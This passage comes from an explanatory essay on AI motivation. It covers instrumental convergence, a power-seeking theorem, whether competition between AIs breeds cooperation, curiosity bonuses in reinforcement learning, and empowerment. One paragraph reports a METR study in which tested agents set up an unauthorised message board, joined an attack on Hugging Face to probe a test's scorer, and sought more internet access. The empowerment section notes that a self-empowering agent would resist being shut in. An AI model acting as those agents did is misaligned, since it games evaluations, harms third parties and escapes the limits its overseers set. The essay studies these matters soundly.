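- Goal-content integrity. If someone changes its goal to counting sand, it will stop calculating pi, so it has a reason to prevent the change.
- Cognitive enhancement. A better reasoner would find faster ways to calculate.
- Technological perfection. Better algorithms and hardware produce more digits from the same energy.
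- Resource acquisition. More computers and more energy produce more digits.

Bostrom objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests that an AI experiences these goals as urges, like hunger, that it may or may not manage to resist. He points out that most adults have good instrumental reasons to fill out their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The distinction affects what an agent will do, because an instrumental goal should disappear when it stops being useful. If the pi calculator knows that an identical copy will carry on its work, it has little reason to protect itself, whereas an agent with a built-in drive to survive would still try to protect itself.

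Bostrom's own exceptions show how much the thesis depends on circumstances. An agent may change its final goals, for example to persuade possible partners that it will keep its promises. It may also do without more intelligence if it can get reliable advice. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

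Information is a useful case because seeking it can look much like curiosity. The standard measure of its value is the expected result of the agent's best decision with the information, minus the expected result of its best decision without it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a key worth 10 points is in a blue box and a 30% chance that it is in a red one, and the agent may open only one box. If it opens the blue one, it can expect 7 points. If it could find out first where the key is, it would be sure of 10, so the information is worth 3 points. If it could open both boxes without losing points, the information would be worth nothing, because the agent would get the key anyway.

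In this model, information that could never change a decision is worth nothing. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts that agents will investigate many things, but it gives them no reason to open a box they know is irrelevant to their plans. Bostrom notes that the model leaves out agents that value knowledge for its own sake.

An agent with a modest final goal can still have ambitious instrumental goals. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to recheck the count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking uses up nothing it cares about. An agent that also wanted to limit its effort or use of resources would stop early.

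### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom argues informally that resources and survival help with most goals. A small example shows how one could prove a claim like this. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, while the right door leads to a hall where the agent can still choose between outcomes B, C and D. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, the right door has a 75% chance of being the better choice.

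The result does not depend on the particular values the agent gives the outcomes. Any four different values can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways, and A, the only outcome behind the left door, gets the highest value in 6 of them. In the other 18, the right door is better because it keeps B, C and D open, even though none of these goals is about doors or freedom. If the left door meant being switched off and the right door left a thousand outcomes open, the right door would be better for 1,000 goals in 1,001.

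Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a given position as, roughly, the reward it could collect from there if it acted as well as possible, averaged over many reward functions. If each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the best of the three behind the hall's doors is worth 0.75 on average and a single outcome 0.5, so the agent has more power in the hall. (Empowerment, which some researchers use as a reward, is a different measure.) The theorem covers environments with a certain symmetry, which means roughly that every outcome behind one choice can be matched with a similar outcome behind the other, and the other has some left over. If the rewards in any reward function are then shuffled among situations, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the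 choice with more options as will favour the other.

Several assumptions limit what the theorem implies for real systems:

- The agent faces a finite set of possible situations and always knows which one it is in.
- It acts optimally. The results about final outcomes also assume that it cares about its average reward in the long run.
- Its goals assign values to situations. A goal about the act itself, such as "go through the left door", need not favour keeping options open.
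- The theorem counts all the shuffled goals equally.

The last of these matters most for predicting an AI's goals. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and if they reward outcome A, the best policy is to go left. Claims about "most possible minds" have the same problem. The theorem also describes the best policies for many reward functions, but a trained system need not find the best policy for its reward, and its goal may differ from that reward.

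There is nonetheless some evidence that present systems reason as Omohundro and Bostrom expected. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had been testing in July. Some of their tasks were impossible to solve legitimately. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, said in an interview that September that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it might be useful to the group in general.

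No one had given the agents this instrumental goal, and they explained it in the way the thesis predicts. It was only one incident, though, and a model's written account of its reasons may be incomplete. The agents might also have learned in training that more access usually helps. Someone could test this by giving them a task in which internet access plainly could not help and seeing whether they still sought it.

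### Would competition produce friendship and play?

The goals on Bostrom's list are not very endearing, but Millidge suggests in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) that a world with many competing AIs could also produce motives we would recognise and like. Against the common fear that harsh competition would remove every value except the pursuit of growth, Millidge points out that living things have always competed harshly, and that the result was great diversity and, eventually, us. A species that becomes very common puts pressure on all the others to evolve ways of countering it, so no single design wins everywhere.

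Millidge thinks human values come from the same process. Groups whose members cooperate beat individuals who do not, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger helps maintain cooperation because it makes people punish cheats. Play and curiosity get a learner to explore. Other mammals show versions of these drives, and he expects that societies of AIs might develop something similar.

In a standard model from game theory, two agents each get 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. If one agent cheats, its partner never cooperates again. If *p* is the chance that each round is followed by another, an agent that always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points in total, and one that cheats from the start can expect 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Always cooperating therefore earns at least as much as cheating whenever *p*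 is one half or more.

Millidge thinks agents will develop human-like values only if they meet repeatedly, have roughly equal power, remember how others behaved, communicate well and have something to gain from trade. They must also be unable to calculate the best move in every case, because he regards rules such as "do not steal" as short cuts for creatures that can't. He acknowledges that AIs might not meet these conditions. One AI could become far stronger than the others, several could merge into a single agent, or they might have enough computing power to work out each time whether to betray a partner.

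The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that Millidge conflates two distinctions. The first is between caring about a friend for the friend's own sake and being friendly because it serves some other purpose. The second applies only to behaviour that serves another purpose, and is between doing it out of habit and working it out afresh each time. Competition can make friendly behaviour useful, and an agent may then make a habit of it, but the habit does not last once it stops being useful. For example, as a child Byrnes made a habit of asking his parents to drive him places, and he dropped it almost at once when it no longer served him well.

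The game above illustrates his point. An agent that cares only about points will cooperate when *p* is 0.9 and cheat when *p* is 0.3, and until it cheats, its partner may be unable to tell it from a friend. Byrnes says the same of curiosity and play, and points to Soares's argument that an AI could act curiously without a drive to be curious. Bostrom also warns against relying on instrumental reasons for good conduct, because an agent that behaves well only while doing so serves its goals will stop when its situation changes.

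Byrnes is right that useful behaviour is not the same as valuing something for its own sake, but two of Bostrom's points suggest how an agent could come to value something that way. If others can inspect its goals, an agent that keeps promises only when it benefits may lose deals to one that wants to keep them, so it has a reason to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal. Millidge expects AIs to be able to read one another's internal states, which would make pretending harder. And if training gave an agent an attachment to others before it became a good strategist, goal-content integrity would give it a reason to keep that attachment.

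Even then, it might not befriend humans. One commenter on the talk compares AI societies to a world of corporations, which can have reputations and make agreements although nobody cares about them for their own sake. Another points out that humans have cooperated mostly with humans of similar power and have treated other species badly. Someone who appears to be Millidge accepts much of this in a reply, writing that competition has sometimes produced good things but does not do so reliably, and that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, considers the possibility that good values have built-in disadvantages in competition with other values.

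### What a general theory would have to include

Suppose a robot that opens boxes regularly stops work to recharge. It may have worked out that a flat battery would keep it from finishing. If so, it should keep working when it has enough charge to open the last box, or when another robot could finish the job just as well. Or it may have an alarm that puts recharging ahead of everything else below a certain level of charge, in which case it will leave the last box unopened even if it has enough charge to open it. To change the behaviour, someone would have to change the robot's goal or its beliefs about the battery in the first case, and the alarm in the second.

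A general theory of motivation has to cover both means-end reasoning and the mechanisms that an agent's architecture adds to it. It also has to include the agent's training history, or evolutionary history for an animal, to explain how the agent came to have a particular goal or alarm. If every robot that let its battery run flat scored badly, training could have produced either a robot that works out that it needs to recharge or one with a low-battery alarm. The history also helps predict where the behaviour might go wrong. A robot that always trained with a charger under a green lamp might go to the nearest green lamp when its battery runs low.

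Means-end reasoning is the part of motivation that very different minds are most likely to share, and it is enough to explain why they would all look for information that could change their decisions. It can't explain why an agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake would open a box it knows to be useless. That would take a built-in mechanism or a tendency learned in training.

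## How is curiosity turned into a reward that a machine can pursue?

A programmer can get an agent to open useless boxes by adding code that rewards it for finding something new. Programmers usually do this because reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, so an agent that has never earned a reward has nothing to learn from. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a treasure hunter crosses rooms full of traps. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards, and a program that presses buttons at random may never earn one.

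The usual remedy is an exploration bonus, an intrinsic reward that the code adds to the reward for the task:

*r* = *e* + β · *i*

Here *e* is the extrinsic reward for a step, *i* is the bonus and β is the weight given to the bonus. Researchers have computed *i* in several ways, and the choice of method largely determines what the agent will do.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in the same situation before:

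*i* = 1/√*n*(*s*),

where *n*(*s*) is the number of visits to situation *s* so far, including this one. The first visit earns 1, the second 0.71 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root comes from statistics, because the uncertainty of an estimate based on *n* observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A bonus of 1/*n* would fade faster. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof that bonuses which fade that fast cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because they lead the agent to explore too little.

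Counting works in a small maze but not in a video game, where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Every count then stays close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a "pseudo-count", which the code computes as follows:

1. A statistical model estimates the probability ρ of the current screen from all the screens the agent has seen.
2. The model learns from the current screen and estimates its probability again. Call the new value ρ′.
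3. The pseudo-count is *N̂* = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If one more sighting barely changes the probability, the screen was already familiar and *N̂* is large. If the model just keeps a tally, and 3 of the 10 screens so far were identical to this one, then ρ is 3/10 before the new sighting, ρ′ is 4/11 after it, and the formula gives exactly 3. A model that also recognizes similarities will partly count screens that are similar but not identical.

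### Rewarding surprise

Another approach is to have the agent predict what it will see next and reward it for being wrong:

*i* = ‖*ŝ* − *s*′‖²,

where *ŝ* is the predicted observation and *s*′ is the actual one. The code subtracts one from the other number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. The idea is that predictions are usually worst where the agent has least experience, so the reward should lead it to unfamiliar places.

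The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built an agent of this kind in 1990. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he describes its design as optimistic because it assumed that a predictor with a large error would improve. The predictor may not improve if events are random or too complicated for it to learn. For example, nobody can predict the next pattern of dots on a television showing static, so an agent rewarded for its prediction errors could watch it forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

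### Rewarding improvement

In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward from the predictor's error to its improvement. Learning progress, in its simplest form, is

*i* = ε(before) − ε(after),

where ε is the error on some event before and after the agent learns from a new observation. Static earns nothing, since the error is as large afterwards as it was before.

A version from 1995 uses probabilities. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *w*(*h*), which an observation changes to *w*′(*h*). Its information gain is

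*i* = Σ *w*′(*h*) · log₂[*w*′(*h*)/*w*(*h*)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and the result is in bits. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that all the boxes in a room hold keys and that none do. When it opens one and finds a key, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 1, and the agent gains 1 bit. The next box gives it nothing. Tossing a coin that it knows to be fair also gives it nothing, although it can never predict the result.

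Schmidhuber's most general version is compression progress. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a shorter way to describe it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

*i*(*t*+1) = *C*(*p*(*t*), *h*) − *C*(*p*(*t*+1), *h*).

In this formula *h* is the whole history up to time *t*+1, *p*(*t*) is the agent's compression program at time *t*, and *C* measures how many bits that program needs to describe the history. The code must test the old and new programs on the same history. Otherwise the agent could get a reward just because its latest observations happened to be simple. If an agent has stored 1,000 flashes of a lamp as 1,000 bits and then finds a 50-bit rule that reproduces them, it gets a reward of 950 and nothing more from that lamp.

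Schmidhuber uses this formula to explain why a dark room and a screen of static are both boring. The agent can already describe the dark room in very few bits, and it will never find a shorter description of the static. The agent is interested in data with a pattern it has not found yet. What counts as interesting depends on the learner as well as the data. The digits of pi look random to a program that only gathers statistics, but a short program can compute them.

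He also applied the theory to music, jokes and science, and compared his grin when he learned to juggle with his daughter's when she first stood up. He chose these examples to fit the theory, but he also proposed a proper test, which is to ask people learning a pattern whether they enjoy it most when their predictions are improving fastest.

### A clock, a television and a puzzle

Suppose an agent visits each of three objects ten times. One is a clock that it can already predict perfectly, so its error is always 0. Another is a television showing static, where its error is always 1.0. The last is a puzzle that it can learn: its error is 1.0 on the first visit and falls by 0.1 each time, reaching 0 after the tenth. The total bonuses are:

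| Object | Prediction error | Learning progress | Visit count | Visit count if every image of static is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered clock | 0 | 0 | 5.02 | 5.02 |
| Static | 10 | 0 | 5.02 | 10 |
| Learnable puzzle | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.02 | 5.02 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error should end up in front of the television. An agent rewarded for learning progress should work on the puzzle until it has mastered it, after which it has no reason to prefer any of the three objects. A count-based agent earns 1/√n for its nth visit to an object, so ten visits to any of them earn 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√10, or about 5.02, whether or not there is anything to learn. If the code treats each image of static as a new situation, every look at the television counts as a first visit, and the count-based agent gets stuck there too.

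All of these rewards can be described as rewards for novelty, but they lead to different behaviour. Predicting what a "novelty-seeking" agent will do requires knowing which formula the programmer used and which situations the code treats as the same.

Bellemare and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the information gain from a screen is never more than its count-based bonus, 1/√*N̂*. An agent with the count-based bonus therefore explores at least as much as one rewarded for information gain. But the bonus can exceed the information gain, so a screen can earn a large bonus even when there is nothing to learn from it.

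### Keeping the agent away from the static

Learning progress avoids the problem in theory, but measuring it takes a lot of computation because the code has to keep testing whether the predictor has improved. Several researchers have looked for solutions that need less.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, kept prediction error but changed what the agent has to predict. They give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that predicts every pixel would stay interested in the leaves for ever, although they make no difference to it. Their method has four steps:

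1. A neural network turns each image *s* into a shorter list of numbers φ(*s*), called its features.
2. The network trains on guessing which action the agent took, given the features before and after. It has no reason to record the leaves, because they do not help it to guess.
3. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action.
4. The bonus is *i* = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(*s*′) − φ(*s*′)‖², where φ̂(*s*′) is the prediction, φ(*s*′) is the actual result and η sets the scale.

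This deals with a television that the agent can't affect, but if the agent's own actions change the picture at random, the features may well record the picture. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this weakness in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, using a maze with a television that the agent could control. They point out that an agent that causes the randomness itself can keep collecting rewards without making progress.

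Later that year several of the same researchers proposed random network distillation. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give the agent a prediction problem that has nothing to do with what happens next:

1. The code creates a neural network *f* with random weights and never changes it. For any image *x*, it produces a fixed but meaningless list of numbers *f*(*x*).
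2. Another network, *f̂*, learns to copy those numbers, using the images that the agent meets.
3. The bonus is *i* = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖², the error of the copy.

The second network copies *f* well on familiar images and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. Since *f* always gives the same output for a given image, the second network never has to predict a chance event. An agent watching coin tosses can't predict whether the next one will be heads, but its second network soon learns *f*'s outputs for pictures of heads and tails, and the bonus disappears. Static is harder because every image is different, so the bonus fades only to the extent that the network learns to copy *f* on images it has never seen.

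*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two other serious drawbacks of the method. The random network needs suitable starting weights, and the bonus eventually disappears everywhere as the copy gets better. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target numbers from a probability distribution.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) compares methods that include two further solutions. One trains several predictors and rewards the agent where they disagree. They should disagree about an unfamiliar puzzle, but after seeing enough static they should all predict the same average grey. The other estimates how noisy each situation is and subtracts that from the prediction error. The paper's own method returns to learning progress. Its bonus is the expected error of the previous version of the predictor minus the error of the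 current version.

### Adding the bonus to the task reward

The weight β sets how much of the task an agent will give up for novelty. Suppose a job earns 1 point for every ten steps of work, and a television showing static gives a bonus of *i* = 1 at every step. Working earns 0.1 a step and watching earns β, so the agent should watch television whenever β is above 0.1.

But lowering β helps only after the agent has discovered that the job earns points. Until then, watching television is the best option it has found at any β above zero. This is also when programmers most need a bonus, since an agent that finds task rewards easily can do without one.

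Bellemare and colleagues tried several values of β and chose 0.05, so the bonus was 0.05/√(*N̂* + 0.01), where *N̂* is the screen's pseudo-count. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. A completely new screen earns 0.5, a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 earns about 0.05, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earns 0.005.

Prediction errors are hard to weight because their size varies from game to game and shrinks as the agent learns. Burda and colleagues therefore divide their random-network bonus by a running estimate of how much the total bonus varies. Training normally counts no rewards after "game over". They argue that this would make a curious agent too cautious, because it would lose all its future discoveries by dying, whereas a human player only has to start again. So they count future bonuses across games, but not future points. If points carried over too, the agent could collect an easy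 reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

### Curious programs in video games

In their 2016 experiments, Bellemare and colleagues added the pseudo-count bonus to existing learning programs. Most earlier agents scored close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge and never saw most of the 24 rooms on its first level. With the bonus, an agent learned to pass through 15 of them within 50 million frames of play, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The effect across Atari games was smaller. Another program, trained on 60 games, failed to beat random play by at least 50% in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

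Pathak and colleagues tested their method in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, based on the game Doom. The agent earned a single point for finding a vest. When it started 270 steps away by the best route, the learning program found the vest every time with the curiosity bonus and never without it. An earlier method that rewards information gain reached 46%, although with a different learning algorithm. When the agent started 350 steps away, the program found the vest in 66% of runs with the bonus and in none without it. Each program seems to have had only three runs, so 66% probably means two out of three.

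The team also replaced 40% of the agent's view with static. The curious agent still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. This supports the claim that the learned features filter out irrelevant noise. But the agent could not influence the static, so the test does not cover noise that an agent can control, such as a television with a remote.

They then trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, presumably because dying kept it from seeing anything new. It could not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Since the agent always fell in, it never got a reward for reaching the other side, and so had no signal that there was more to explore.

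Results on later levels show how such a drive can fade. The agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After more training there on curiosity alone, it covered only 98. The researchers think it kept reaching a point it could not pass, had already learned everything before that point, and slowly lost its skills because it was earning almost no reward. They compare this to boredom, although a bored person usually stops an activity without forgetting how to do it.

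The larger study by Burda and colleagues trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The researchers hid the ends of games from the agents because a program can score well in Breakout just by trying to stay alive. Dying still reduced a curious agent's reward because it returned the agent to the familiar start of the game. The agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they predicted learned features, and in 70% when they predicted features from a network with random weights.

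Beating random play is an easy standard to meet, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random. The researchers also suggest that the agents may have succeeded partly because of how the games were designed. Designers reward good play with new scenes, so an agent that looks for new scenes ends up playing well. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks creates more complicated patterns of bricks. In an office, nothing would guarantee that a curious robot's discoveries were good for the business.

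Random network distillation produced better results still. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues report that an agent trained on the bonus alone found 21 rooms in one of its runs. It picked up keys because they opened doors to new rooms, but it stopped repeating actions that scored points once they became familiar. With game points added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. They believed it was the first program to beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal data. Most of their experiments used nearly 2 billion frames, about 20 times as many as the 6,600-point run of 2016, so the new bonus does not account for all of the improvement.

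### Exploration bonuses for language models

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics or programming. This can raise the same difficulty as Montezuma's Revenge. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing about which was more promising. A novelty bonus could encourage more varied attempts, but developers would have to define what counts as new.

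Counting exact texts would not work, because nearly every answer would count as new, like the images of static. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments can write about 10⁴⁷ different passages using just ten of them at a time. Rewarding prediction error has a similar weakness, because a string of random characters is very hard to predict and would earn a high reward.

One alternative is to count only the final answers. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets 12 six times and 15 twice. A correct answer earns 1 point, and each attempt also earns a bonus of 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts with the same answer. If 12 is correct, each attempt that reached it earns 1.20 and each of the others earns 0.35. The bonus is never more than 0.5, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. If both answers are wrong, each 12 earns 0.20 and each 15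 earns 0.35, so training pushes the model away from its more common mistake, but towards the rarer one. The bonus also gives no credit for reaching the same answer by a new method.

Curiosity can also help decide what a language model should practise. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, cite MAGELLAN, a 2025 system in which language-model agents choose among many goals by predicting their own learning progress. OMNI instead asks a language model which tasks are interesting, on the theory that it has picked up human ideas of what is new and worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI's approach works in practice but doubt that it will always be enough, because the tasks that would teach a person most may not be the ones that would teach a machine most, and a language model has no special insight into what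 it is about to learn.

The choice of material matters most when a model trains on text it wrote itself, which leads to a failure known as model collapse if done naively. Selecting for novelty alone could let in a lot of noise, so the system needs a way to find material that is both new and learnable.

### Is any of this curiosity?

Some psychologists object to equating curiosity with a taste for novelty. Holm and Schrater (2024), in *Novelty seeking is neither necessary nor sufficient for curiosity or creativity*, suggest that curiosity and creativity may both come from a drive for knowledge. Novelty is not sufficient for curiosity, since every image of television static is new and hardly anyone wants to see the next one. It doesn't seem necessary either, since a person who has owned a clock for twenty years may suddenly wonder how it works.

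Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, make a different objection. A reward for reaching a situation encourages the agent to go back to it or to others like it, but a curious person who sees part of a word on a mug turns the mug round, reads the word and loses interest.

Specific curiosity is the desire for a particular piece of information. Berlyne distinguished exploring to find out something specific from exploring to relieve boredom. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) lists five properties of specific curiosity. It aims at something the person knows they do not know. It stops once they find the answer. People seek out things that will make them curious, such as mystery novels. Each episode is temporary,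 and what people learn builds on what they already know. Someone who enjoys a novel goes back to the bookshop for a different one instead of buying the same book again.

To show that a machine could have some of these properties, Ady and colleagues built a simple agent that moves around a grid of 11 by 11 squares. The central square makes it curious, and the answer is on another square chosen at random from one row. The agent keeps two sets of values:

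- *V* stores its lasting preferences among squares.
- *V*(curious) is a temporary guide to the answer, which the code erases when the agent arrives. It is zero at the answer and negative elsewhere.

While the agent is curious, it follows the temporary values straight to the answer. At each step the code also updates its lasting preferences, using

δ = *R* + γ*V*(*x*′) − [*V*(*x*) + *V*(curious)(*x*)],

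where *x* is the current square, *x*′ is the next one, *R* is the reward (always zero here) and γ is the discount on later rewards. A positive δ raises the value of the current square. Since *V*(curious) is never positive, subtracting it tends to raise the lasting value of squares where the agent was curious. In 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the central square gained the most value and the agent learned to head for it more and more directly. The squares that held answers gained little.

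This agent behaves more like someone returning to a bookshop than a count-based agent does, but the programmers did the hardest part by specifying which square would make it curious and where the answer would be. The agent can't notice a gap in its own knowledge, which is the first step in Murayama and Jach's account of curiosity.

The objection applies to some bonuses more than others. A reward for prediction error keeps an agent coming back to static, but a reward for learning progress can run out, as it does in the example above as soon as the puzzle is solved. The agent gets that reward after it has learned something, so to seek out things it can learn from, it must have found such things before or have some way to predict them.

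A sealed box with a glass lid can distinguish these rewards from each other, as well as curiosity from habit. If an agent can see the contents and predict exactly how the open box will look, it gets no prediction-error bonus for opening it. An agent with specific curiosity would also have no question left to answer. A count-based agent would still get a bonus if it had never seen that box open.

### Predicting where there is more to learn

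Learning progress and compression progress measure what an agent has already learned, but to decide how to spend its time, the agent needs to know what it is likely to learn next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from more effort, and they ask when past progress predicts future progress well.

They picture the shortest description an agent has found for some data as a line that drops each time it discovers a new pattern. Let *m* be the point of the last drop and *t* the point the search has reached, both measured by the complexity, in bits, of the patterns considered so far. The probability of another drop is then roughly

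2^−(*t* − *m*).

If the search has gone 3 bits without progress, the chance of further progress is about 1 in 8. After 10 bits, it is about 1 in 1,000. These figures omit a correction that depends on the length of the data. The size and number of earlier discoveries hardly matter in this theory, although many existing systems rely mainly on the size of the latest improvement.

The result depends on which data the agent is likely to meet. The estimate above holds if short data are more likely than long data, and also if data that a short program can produce are more likely. The second assumption is more optimistic and multiplies the expected further progress by about ¼(*k* − *t* − 1)(*k* − *t*), where *k* is the length of the shortest description found so far. A gap of 21 bits between *k* and *t* therefore makes the expected progress about 105 times as large. A third assumption, which also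 treats data that take a long time to compute as less likely, makes the expected progress almost zero.

The proofs involve running times far beyond any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested the idea on three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. They ran about 120 million programs in one, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third, each for up to 100,000 steps. In all three, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement followed on average. The programs were tiny, though, and none was a neural network learning about the world.

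The rule also holds only on average. When the agent in the earlier example finishes the puzzle on its tenth visit, it has just made progress, so under the rule it would return for an eleventh and learn nothing. The rule could also lead an agent to stop too early in a world with many layers of patterns, such as biology or the weather, where one discovery often leads to new puzzles. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect that a long record of discoveries would be a better guide there than the date of the last one, but they have not yet worked out which assumptions about the world would make that true.

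## What other built-in drives have been proposed for artificial agents?

Rewards for novelty and learning give an agent a reason to find things out. Researchers have also proposed drives to gain control, practise skills, keep conditions steady, bring about preferred observations and care about people. An agent with one of these drives might open the same sealed box as a curious agent, but for a different reason.

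### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. The formula puts a number on this kind of preparedness:

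E(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′), where *I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*).

*A* is the agent's action in situation *s*, and *S*′ is what it observes afterwards. *H*(*S*′) is the uncertainty about that observation before the action is known, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later observations.

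If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put:

- In the open it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.
- In a corner, walls block two of the moves. That leaves three squares, or 1.58 bits.
- In a locked cell one square wide, every action has the same result, and log₂ 1 = 0.

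An agent can also look more than one move ahead. In open space, two moves make 25 possible sequences, but they lead to only 13 different squares, so two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits.

A television showing static adds nothing, because the agent's actions do not determine the picture. A remote control with eight working channels is worth 3 bits even if the agent never watches any of them, because the formula measures what the agent could do.

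Maximising empowerment keeps an agent out of dead ends, but it is a poor substitute for curiosity. Salge and colleagues note that an agent with high empowerment has no reason to explore, even if it knows little about its environment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such an agent could stay in a small area where it can switch among many states.

An agent that maximises its own empowerment is built to seek power. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek power when it helps with their other goals, but for this agent power is the final goal. Anyone who might lock it in a cell directly threatens that goal. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so the drive includes an aversion to dying. An agent with five possible moves can have at most 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment, but the limit rises with every extra step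 it plans ahead and every tool that gives it new actions.

Until recently, most experiments on empowerment used very small environments. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) were able to use larger ones by treating empowerment as the number of skills an agent could carry out from where it is. Their agents gathered resources, changed their surroundings and survived, and in the survival game Crafter they built a house. Much of this behavior resembles Bostrom's list of instrumental goals.

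Researchers can also measure the influence of language-model agents without training them to seek it. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated how strongly agents' actual choices affected what happened later in text games, on websites and in tasks with software tools. Agents with more influence tended to do better at their tasks. In one grid game, an agent shut in by immovable boxes had very little influence, while one that could push the boxes had much more.

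### Empowering someone else

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent. They trained language models to empower the user instead. Such an assistant doesn't have to know what the user wants, just as someone can unlock a door without knowing where the person inside will go.

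Their assistants suggest code while a programmer types. The method assumes that a programmer has little influence over the program while typing its predictable parts, so the assistant should write those. It has four steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate how probable each possible length of the continuation is.
3. Keep the longest piece whose probability is above a set threshold.
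4. Train the assistant to write that piece, leaving the next decision to the programmer.

Eighteen people tried one of these assistants and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight percent expected to enjoy the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. When another language model played the programmer, the method raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over more conventional training.

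These results support stopping at decision points, but they are weaker evidence for empowerment as a general aim. Predictability is only a rough proxy for influence, all the tasks were competitive programming problems, and a language model wrote the example programs used in training.

A more basic difficulty is that people can have a great deal of influence over things they do not care about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. A robot can give her either of two control panels:

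- The first has seven switches that help with none of the goals. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- The second lets her reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises a person's empowerment will give her the useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also considered rewarding the robot when events reveal which goal the person was pursuing. This fails too, because a panel that reliably delivers the wrong goal reveals as much about what she was pursuing as one that delivers the right goal.

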